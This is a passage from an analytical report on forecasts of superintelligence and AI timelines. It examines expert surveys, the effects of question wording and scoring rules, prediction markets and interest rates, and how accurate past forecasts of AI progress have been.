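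Scepticism also varies with where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might recursively improve itself, but academics were more doubtful than company researchers that growth would be explosive. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results, which is a reason to listen to them. They also chose to work at companies whose plans depend on rapid progress, so they may have been more optimistic from the start.

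Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarming short-term forecasts as outliers even among people who worry about AI risk, most of whom think in terms of a few years rather than a few months. It quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion as saying that METR's redacted report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" leaves open how much weight Cotra gives that implication, so her statement isn't a forecast of one year.

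Some critics give no probability. Kelly thinks that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power rather than intelligence, and have argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Someone who thinks a question is confused has no more reason to answer 0 percent than 50 percent. People who think this probably answer fewer surveys, so the published medians could be higher or lower than the whole field's, depending on what the people who didn't answer would have said.

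Some of those who do answer may not have a settled view. Nearly 18 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, or about 30 people, ticked a box saying that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI. Yet only seven respondents said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50 percent. Unless many of the 30 or so skipped the question about probability, at least 20 of them expected HLMI to become more likely than not, even though they had said that no research method would contribute to it.

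### What the forecasters disagree about

Erdil says that his main difference with Kokotajlo is over the "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that needs no more than a roughly fixed stock of chips and data and fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months. An explosion before 2029 requires two things. AI has to take over AI research in time, and the feedback then has to be strong enough. Suppose one forecaster gives the first a 75 percent chance and, if it happens, gives the second 70 percent. Her probability of an explosion is

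0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 53%.

If another forecaster agrees about the first but gives the second only a 25 percent chance, his answer is about 19 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a disagreement about what happens after AI takes over research could explain the whole gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts.

In practice, their dates for automation probably also differ, partly because they disagree about how strong the feedback is. Weak feedback would delay the later stages of automation, because AI would do less to speed up the remaining work.

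The gap between 20 and 50 percent is also smaller than it sounds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and 50 percent is even odds, so evidence four times as likely if there is an early explosion as if there isn't would take a person from Erdil's figure to 50 percent. Seeing a coin land heads twice is equally strong evidence that it has two heads rather than being fair. According to Patel, both men agree that the difference isn't huge and that either probability is high enough to require a plan.

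The difference between Christiano and the surveyed researchers is much larger, and much of it is about timing. Suppose someone accepts the latest survey's median of a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2042, and the 2022 survey's median of a 60 percent chance of vastly better AI within 30 years of HLMI. If that 60 percent applies whenever HLMI arrives, the chance of vastly better AI by 2072 is at least 30 percent. Christiano gives about that much to the next 12 months alone. The survey-based figure also includes futures in which AI becomes vastly cheaper but not vastly more capable, so the implied probability of superintelligence could be lower.

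Some of the remaining differences come from definitions. thezvi counts AI that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, whereas the AI Futures Project reserves the word for a much later stage. Alexander gives a 75 percent chance that "superhuman" AI follows AGI within 10 years. This can be several systems, with one better than Einstein at physics and another better than Mozart at music. He gives a 50 percent chance that AGI is followed within 10 years by what he calls "Bostromian" superintelligence, which could bring about a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. This second kind depends on achievement as well as ability, and he thinks the need for tinkering and the slow spread of new technology could hold it back.

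### Which numbers can be compared

Müller and Bostrom's 75 percent and the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent answer different questions, so one person could accept both, and neither is more optimistic about AI than the other. The first estimate assumes that human-level AI exists and has 30 years to improve. The second allows for the chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive by 2028.

The Cybernews figures are shares of researchers, so they aren't probabilities of superintelligence either. If 21 percent expect it in six to ten years, each of them may be nearly certain or just picking the most likely option. If everyone in a group gave a 30 percent chance to that period and 40 percent to a later one, the share choosing six to ten years could be zero.

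Patel summarized Erdil's estimate as about a 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave 10 to 20 percent for a software-only singularity over the next three years, which run until late 2029. If the chance is the same each month, 20 percent over three years is equivalent to about 14 percent by the end of 2028. The gap between Erdil's estimate and Kokotajlo's may therefore be wider than it appears in Patel's summary.

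Christiano's one in three and the AI Futures Project's range are easier to compare, because both forecasters assume no deliberate slowdown and cover roughly the next year. Superintelligence is harder to reach than TED-AI, and Christiano's period ends about six weeks earlier, so someone who otherwise agrees with him should give TED-AI a higher probability, perhaps 50 percent. Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project do disagree about when AI research will be automated, which they define in nearly the same way. Redwood Research gives less than 30 percent by the end of 2028, far below the AI Futures Project's "likely" in 2027, though Redwood Research's author might give a higher figure after METR's report.

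The assumption that nobody slows down matters because some of the forecasters who make it are trying to bring about a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, and Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Suppose a reader accepts a 50 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown large enough to rule it out. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 50 percent, or 35 percent. If the slowdown happens and TED-AI doesn't arrive, the 50 percent forecast won't have been wrong, because it applied only if nobody slowed down.

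## How do the wording and scoring of a question change the answer?

AI Impacts' surveys produce much later dates when the question is about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every *task*. The equivalent date for full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, was 2116, 69 years later. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to think about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service that need a human by definition.

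### Tasks and occupations

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 should therefore give full automation at least the same chance by then. But the answers about occupations don't reach even 20 percent until 2051, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned respondents to questions, so the two groups should have had similar opinions, and the gap probably comes from the questions themselves.

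Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, but this difference can't explain much of the gap between the answers. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 if there is no such disruption, and thinks the chance of no disruption is *d*. Her probability for full automation by then must be at least 0.5 × *d*. To get below 20 percent, she would have to set *d* below 0.4, which means thinking that major disruption is more than 60 percent likely.

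Before estimating when all occupations could be automated, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have pushed their estimates later. Grace and her colleagues suggest that some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this last mistake, saying that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment, which the question rules out.

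A third method gave an answer close to the HLMI date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they joined it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This is some reason to trust the HLMI date more, although the pace may change and each estimate covers only one area.

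### A date or a probability

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers reached 50 percent after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. The raw answers that Adamczewski lists show the same effect. The median respondent in the first group put the 50 percent point 20 years away, but the median respondent in the second group gave only a 30 percent chance within 20 years.

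Grace and her colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. One possible explanation for the difference is that asking for the year when the probability reaches 90 percent suggests that such a year exists, while asking for a probability makes it easy to answer zero. The survey's question about vastly better AI used fixed periods of 2 and 30 years after HLMI. If the effect also applies to that question, respondents asked to name a year would have predicted a shorter gap between HLMI and superintelligence than the published medians imply.

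The format of the number can matter even more. Grace and her colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction. The median was 5 percent when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that this is a single surprising result, and that someone who means a tiny chance would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5. The effect is most worrying for very low estimates of the probability of superintelligence, because the people who give them may have no clear sense of the difference between 1 percent and 0.001 percent.

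Analysts' choices also affect the answer. Each respondent supplied only three points, so Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set before averaging. Adamczewski found that some curves fitted badly. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Better curves hardly changed the overall result. It depended more on how he combined the respondents' curves and whether he pooled the questions about tasks and occupations. When he pooled them and used medians instead of means, he got a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103.

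So the same survey can support a 50 percent chance by 2047 or a 20 percent chance by 2048. Adamczewski found that figures like the first, which come from the question about tasks, had received far more publicity. Pooling makes it harder to pick the more convenient date, but if respondents misread one of the questions, it mixes their mistake into the answer. He also recommends showing how much people disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1 percent and another quarter gave more than 60 percent.

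### Who answers

In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, and 15 percent took part. Critics worry that people who take superintelligence seriously were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and by offering $50, which had raised the response rate in a pilot. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit after seeing what the survey was about. Only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

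The known biases shift the forecast in different directions. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

These checks can't rule out a difference in opinion between people who replied and otherwise similar people who didn't. Non-respondents outnumbered respondents by almost six to one, so even a moderate difference would matter. Half of the respondents gave at least 60 percent to vastly better AI within 30 years of HLMI. If only 40 percent of the non-respondents would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be

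0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%,

and the true median would be below 60 percent.

### A vote share that became a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked them what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel rather than a probability.

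The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that he will win. Similarly, two panellists with different beliefs could both answer 23 percent. One might be certain that 23 percent of her colleagues will choose "rapid", because they will disagree about what the word means. The other might see a 23 percent chance that everyone chooses it and a 77 percent chance that nobody does.

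To get from the share to a probability, one has to know how the panel would vote in each case. Let *p* be the probability that progress really is rapid. If a share *a* of the panel would choose "rapid" in that case and a share *b* would choose it otherwise, the expected share is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With *a* at 80 percent and *b* at 10 percent, an expected share of 23 percent means that *p* is about 19 percent. With *a* at 60 percent and *b* at 5 percent, *p* is about 33 percent. Both estimates assume that panellists reported an average over possible futures. But someone who gives a volcano a 30 percent chance of erupting might reasonably guess that zero percent of volcanologists will later say it erupted, since that is the most likely result.

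One of the report's authors defended the question because it gives the institute a basis for paying forecasters, but agreed that the presentation needed to change. By 2 December 2025 the institute had rewritten the result as a prediction about what panellists would say. The institute's question about AGI in 2026 avoids the difficulty by asking for a real probability, though only of most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists.

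The post also objected that even "slow" progress included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and that nobody could choose "less than that". The report's author replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. But a list of options can still shift people's idea of what is normal, and measuring that shift would require a second version of the question with different options.

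### Scores that reward honesty

AI Impacts pays respondents $50 whatever they write, so they earn no more for answering carefully, however well a question is worded. A scoring rule bases the reward on how the answer compares with what happens. Under a *proper* scoring rule, people do best, on average, by stating what they believe.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

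The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is the negative natural log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A 70% forecast scores −ln(0.7) ≈ 0.36 if the event happens and −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.20 if it doesn't.

To see why honesty pays, suppose someone's real credence is *q* and she reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

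She can't change the first term on the right, which comes from her own uncertainty. The second is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The expected logarithmic penalty is also lowest at that point, but some rules that seem sensible don't have this property. The next table gives the expected penalties for someone whose real credence is 30 percent, including under a rule whose penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome.

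| Reported probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 30% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under the plain-distance rule, she does best by saying she is certain the event won't happen. Under the two proper rules, the Brier and logarithmic scores, she does best by answering honestly. If superintelligence arrives, a sceptic who gave it 1 percent gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.01 percent gets 1.00, which is hardly worse. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second is twice the first. The logarithmic score therefore gives people a much stronger reason to think about whether they mean "unlikely" or "practically impossible".

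### When nobody can collect

The proof that forecasters can expect the best score by reporting what they believe assumes that somebody will eventually check the forecast and that the reward is worth the same to them whatever happens. Neither assumption is safe for superintelligence. A payment of $100 in 34 years is worth about $19 today at 5 percent interest, which gives forecasters little reason to spend a week on the question. The judges may also never agree that the event has happened, especially if AI is far beyond humans in some fields but not in others. In that case, forecasters would score best by predicting how the judges will read the definition.

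As with any bet on superintelligence, the payment may also lose its value if the event happens, because people might be dead or very rich. Suppose a forecaster values the reward at only a fraction *v* of its normal worth if superintelligence arrives. Under either proper rule, her best report is then

*qv*/(*qv* + 1 − *q*).

If her real credence is 30 percent and *v* is 0.2, she should report about 8 percent. If the money would be worthless, she should report zero, however likely she thinks superintelligence is. Most forecasters probably don't calculate like this, because they care more about their reputation or the truth than about the prize. If so, they report honestly because of those motives rather than the scoring rule.

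### Nearer events and conditional questions

One substitute is to ask a question that will be resolved sooner and whose answer would be informative about the distant one. The answer has to be uncertain, because a forecaster who is already 90 percent sure that AI will pass some test won't learn much when it does.

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study that tried to find informative events. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, defined as a two-year period with as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency counts as a fourfold increase. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various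 milestones.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and METR concludes that seeing such projects succeed would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already thought that would happen by 2027.

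The first result is odd because the experts' median barely moved, even though AI that outperforms researchers for a month at a time sounds like strong evidence of acceleration. The experts may already have expected it, or the figure may be due to chance, since there were only eight of them. METR itself calls some of its averages fragile.

Conditional questions also work only if forecasters imagine the same condition. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. This may partly explain why the two groups still disagreed so much about what would follow. The superforecasters' medians for four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, were all under 0.5 percent, while the experts' were all over 18 percent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Nobody can score a conditional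 forecast if its condition never comes true.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring removes the wait for an outcome. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, so the organisers can pay her the same week. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested the method in 2021. On questions whose answers they could check, it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people scored on the outcomes. Two separate groups also used it to estimate how different policies would change the number of Covid deaths, and their estimates were similar.

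The method works if the truth is the easiest answer for both groups to converge on, but it discourages a forecaster who thinks she knows better from reporting her own estimate. If she thinks superintelligence by 2040 is 60 percent likely but expects the other group's median to be 20 percent, she scores best by answering 20 percent. This is a serious drawback for this question, because a few people with access to unreleased models may well know something the others don't.

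Markets reward people who disagree with the crowd, but they work less well when the payout is decades away. A ticket that pays $1 in 34 years if superintelligence exists by then might sell for 6 cents. Someone who is certain that it won't exist can buy the opposite ticket for 94 cents and make 6 cents, a return of less than 0.2 percent a year. She would do better with a savings account, so the price can stay at 6 cents even if nearly everyone thinks it is too high. Prices can also stay too low, because people who expect superintelligence may refuse to pay a fair price for a dollar they don't expect to need.

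In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish suggested looking at interest rates instead. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so if many people expect transformative AI, real interest rates should rise long before it arrives. Rates at the time were too low for that expectation to be widespread. Investors who predict rates correctly can profit long before the AI arrives, which avoids the problem of the 34-year ticket. But rates also respond to government debt and many other factors, and they reflect expected growth or catastrophe, so they would not signal a superintelligence that changed the economy slowly.

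### Getting the two sides to talk

Even if scoring can't settle a disagreement, people might learn why they disagree by discussing it. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all experts, gave a median probability of 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The two groups spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, but neither changed its estimate much.

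They also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point. But the two sides hardly disagreed about capability. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work. So a low forecast for catastrophe is poor evidence of a low forecast for superhuman AI.

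### Asking language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about whether AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This question, too, is about danger rather than capability. The models' median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. AI researchers' median answer was 5 percent, and 90 percent of them answered between 0 and 70 percent.

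The agreement would be strong evidence only if the models had reached their answers separately. They learned from much of the same text, including the published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Their agreement may therefore reflect what that text contains. Kauk also thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and adds that developers' training choices may have shaped them too.

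More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, a pattern that simple copying doesn't obviously explain. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7 percent at the lowest prices to 13.2 percent at the highest. This might reflect better reasoning, or only differences in training data. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give these answers when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does that, a language model's probability of superintelligence shouldn't count as additional evidence beyond the human forecasts it may be repeating.

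## How good have forecasts of AI progress been?

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

For a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third said it was 15 to 25 years away. Recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. Experts also named much the same dates as non-experts, so knowing a lot about AI evidently didn't help people predict when a technology that nobody knew how to build would arrive.

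Since 2022, forecasters have also put probabilities on nearer events, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most of the large errors have been underestimates of how fast AI would improve.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability that each group assigned to four results that AI later achieved, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

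| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts thought each result at least twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but they too expected all four not to happen.

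The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, because the tournament also covered subjects such as climate technology, where both expected too much progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. One explanation is that experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. This would have made their forecasts worse on carbon capture but better on AI, so their lead on AI would be partly luck.

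Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a formula that extended the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than the formula.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The institute's standing panel later made the same kind of error. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast, though a commenter pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, so one problem more or less would change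 the score by almost 7 points.

Another question concerned METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80 percent success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

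Mathematics produced the largest surprise. AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, and the median answer was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. The median expert thought the event more likely than not, so the 60 percent forecast wasn't wrong in itself. But if the chance is the same each year for 15 years, 60 percent overall means about 6 percent a year, so the panel would have been surprised to see it happen so soon.

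### People who expected fast progress

Forecasters who took rapid progress seriously did better, though not on everything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. They overestimated the score on a software repair test (88 percent forecast, 81 percent actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62 percent forecast, 82 percent actual). They were furthest off on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and which was $30.4 billion. One entrant, who reviewed the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had also been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

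The AI Futures Project has an unusually detailed forecasting record. In 2021, before he founded it, Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years. Scott Alexander judges that forecast almost entirely right in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, though he isn't neutral, because he helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. The exceptions include American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy, which both came earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, and a wave of AI propaganda that he predicted but that didn't happen.

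That scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that by the end of 2025 the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes that take nine months in the scenario would take about 14. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a higher figure, 75 or 84 percent, but the group thought this gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven of its 15 predictions.

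By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right about Anthropic, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Early that year, the group had graded this acceleration as behind schedule. People outside the group also underestimated it. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

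### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have mostly erred by predicting progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent forecasts as settled, four of them as misses. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code in 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth miss was by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

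The site is anonymous, uses AI models to check its verdicts, and picks the most attention-getting predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Its grading can also mislead. It marks Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists grew, but his claim was about how well machines would read scans. The only prediction it marks correct is Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was at least 16 percent, while Christiano had put it at 8 percent.

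*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared these groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. According to Todd, a reader would have done well to assume that anything the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

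Allowing a forecast three times as long to come true is lenient for longer forecasts. Musk made his in early 2024, about 21 months before his deadline, so this rule would give him until the middle of 2029. Company leaders also use their predictions to raise money, which gives them a reason to name early dates whatever they believe. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon be another test.

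Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it reached 94 percent by September 2026. He gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. But he was too optimistic about revenue. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now.

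### Many misses with one cause

The case against the slow forecasters looks overwhelming if the four tournament results are treated as independent. On that assumption, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures imply about 1 in 500. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally would then favour the experts on AI by about 65 to 1.

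But the four results weren't independent, because a general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. In the extreme case, AI would win Olympiad gold only if it also got the three test scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal, which the experts put at 8.6 percent and the other group at 2.3 percent, so the evidence would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

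Many of the later misses also share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. That one misjudgement would have led a forecaster to underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons.

The errors have gone in both directions. An earlier analysis published by the funder Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

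### Tests and real work

A person can predict test scores well and still misjudge what they mean. In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but chess engines now beat everyone without being generally intelligent.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam thinks forecasters are now making a similar mistake. Using figures the companies released, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. If he is right, the forecasters who appear to have been right about test scores have overestimated how much useful work AI can do.

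Closing a hundredfold gap takes less than seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Naam accepts this kind of arithmetic but says that the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than that between June and October. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Revenue has also grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Revenue doesn't measure ability, but customers have little reason to pay for test scores, so this growth suggests that AI has become more useful for real work.

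### Does accuracy carry over?

In the institute's tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI, were all close to zero. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected AI to outdo human workers at everything by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

This might happen because early progress can look the same with or without an explosion. In the model of AI that improves AI, the first doubling of software quality takes six months whether *b* is 0.5 or 1.43. Someone who believes in the explosion and someone who rejects it would make the same forecast for those six months and earn the same score. The believer would expect the tenth doubling to take about eight days, and the other would expect about seven years. Only later events can show who is right, and by then it may be too late for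 the scores to be useful.

There is also no track record for forecasts of AI far beyond human level across many fields. None has come true, and the early dates that some set have passed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The groups' successes and failures so far all concern AI approaching human ability, or passing it in one field.

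### How far should a run of underestimates move someone?

The panel's members slightly raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 between 2025 and 2026. They used a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both years, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

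Zvi thinks many people should have revised their forecasts much further and sooner, and there is a good argument for this. Someone who has repeatedly underestimated progress, and expects to do so again, should revise her forecast now because she can already predict which way it will move. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, 24 years away. If progress is twice as fast as the panel assumes, the date becomes 2038. If the panel is as far off as Todd was on FrontierMath, where five years of expected progress took about one, it becomes 2031.

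The last of these corrections is too large. FrontierMath was one of the tests on which scores rose fastest, and the panel chose its date in spring 2026, when its members already knew about some of the earlier surprises. People who favor a smaller correction can add that for decades forecasts of human-level AI were too early, so AI doesn't generally arrive sooner than predicted. Zvi himself worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

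Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to superintelligence within ten years. If she thinks the recent run of underestimates was twice as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, her credence should rise to 33 percent. If she agrees with Naam that tests reveal little about real work, she might lower that ratio to 1.2, which would raise her credence to 23 percent. She would reach 80 percent only by treating four underestimates as independent pieces of evidence, each favouring early superintelligence by 2 to 1, but they aren't independent because they share a cause.

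Her credence that superintelligence will *ever* exist should change less than her credence that it will exist within the next ten years, because the forecasters were mainly wrong about speed. AI could reach the level of the best human experts decades earlier than they expected and still go only slightly beyond it.

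## How can someone set and defend a probability of their own?

A person with no inside knowledge of AI companies can still reach a probability by splitting the question into parts. The figures in this example are invented, and readers should replace them with their own. The event is superintelligence by the end of 2050, and the forecaster considers three steps:

- AI matches the best human experts at virtually all mental work by 2040.
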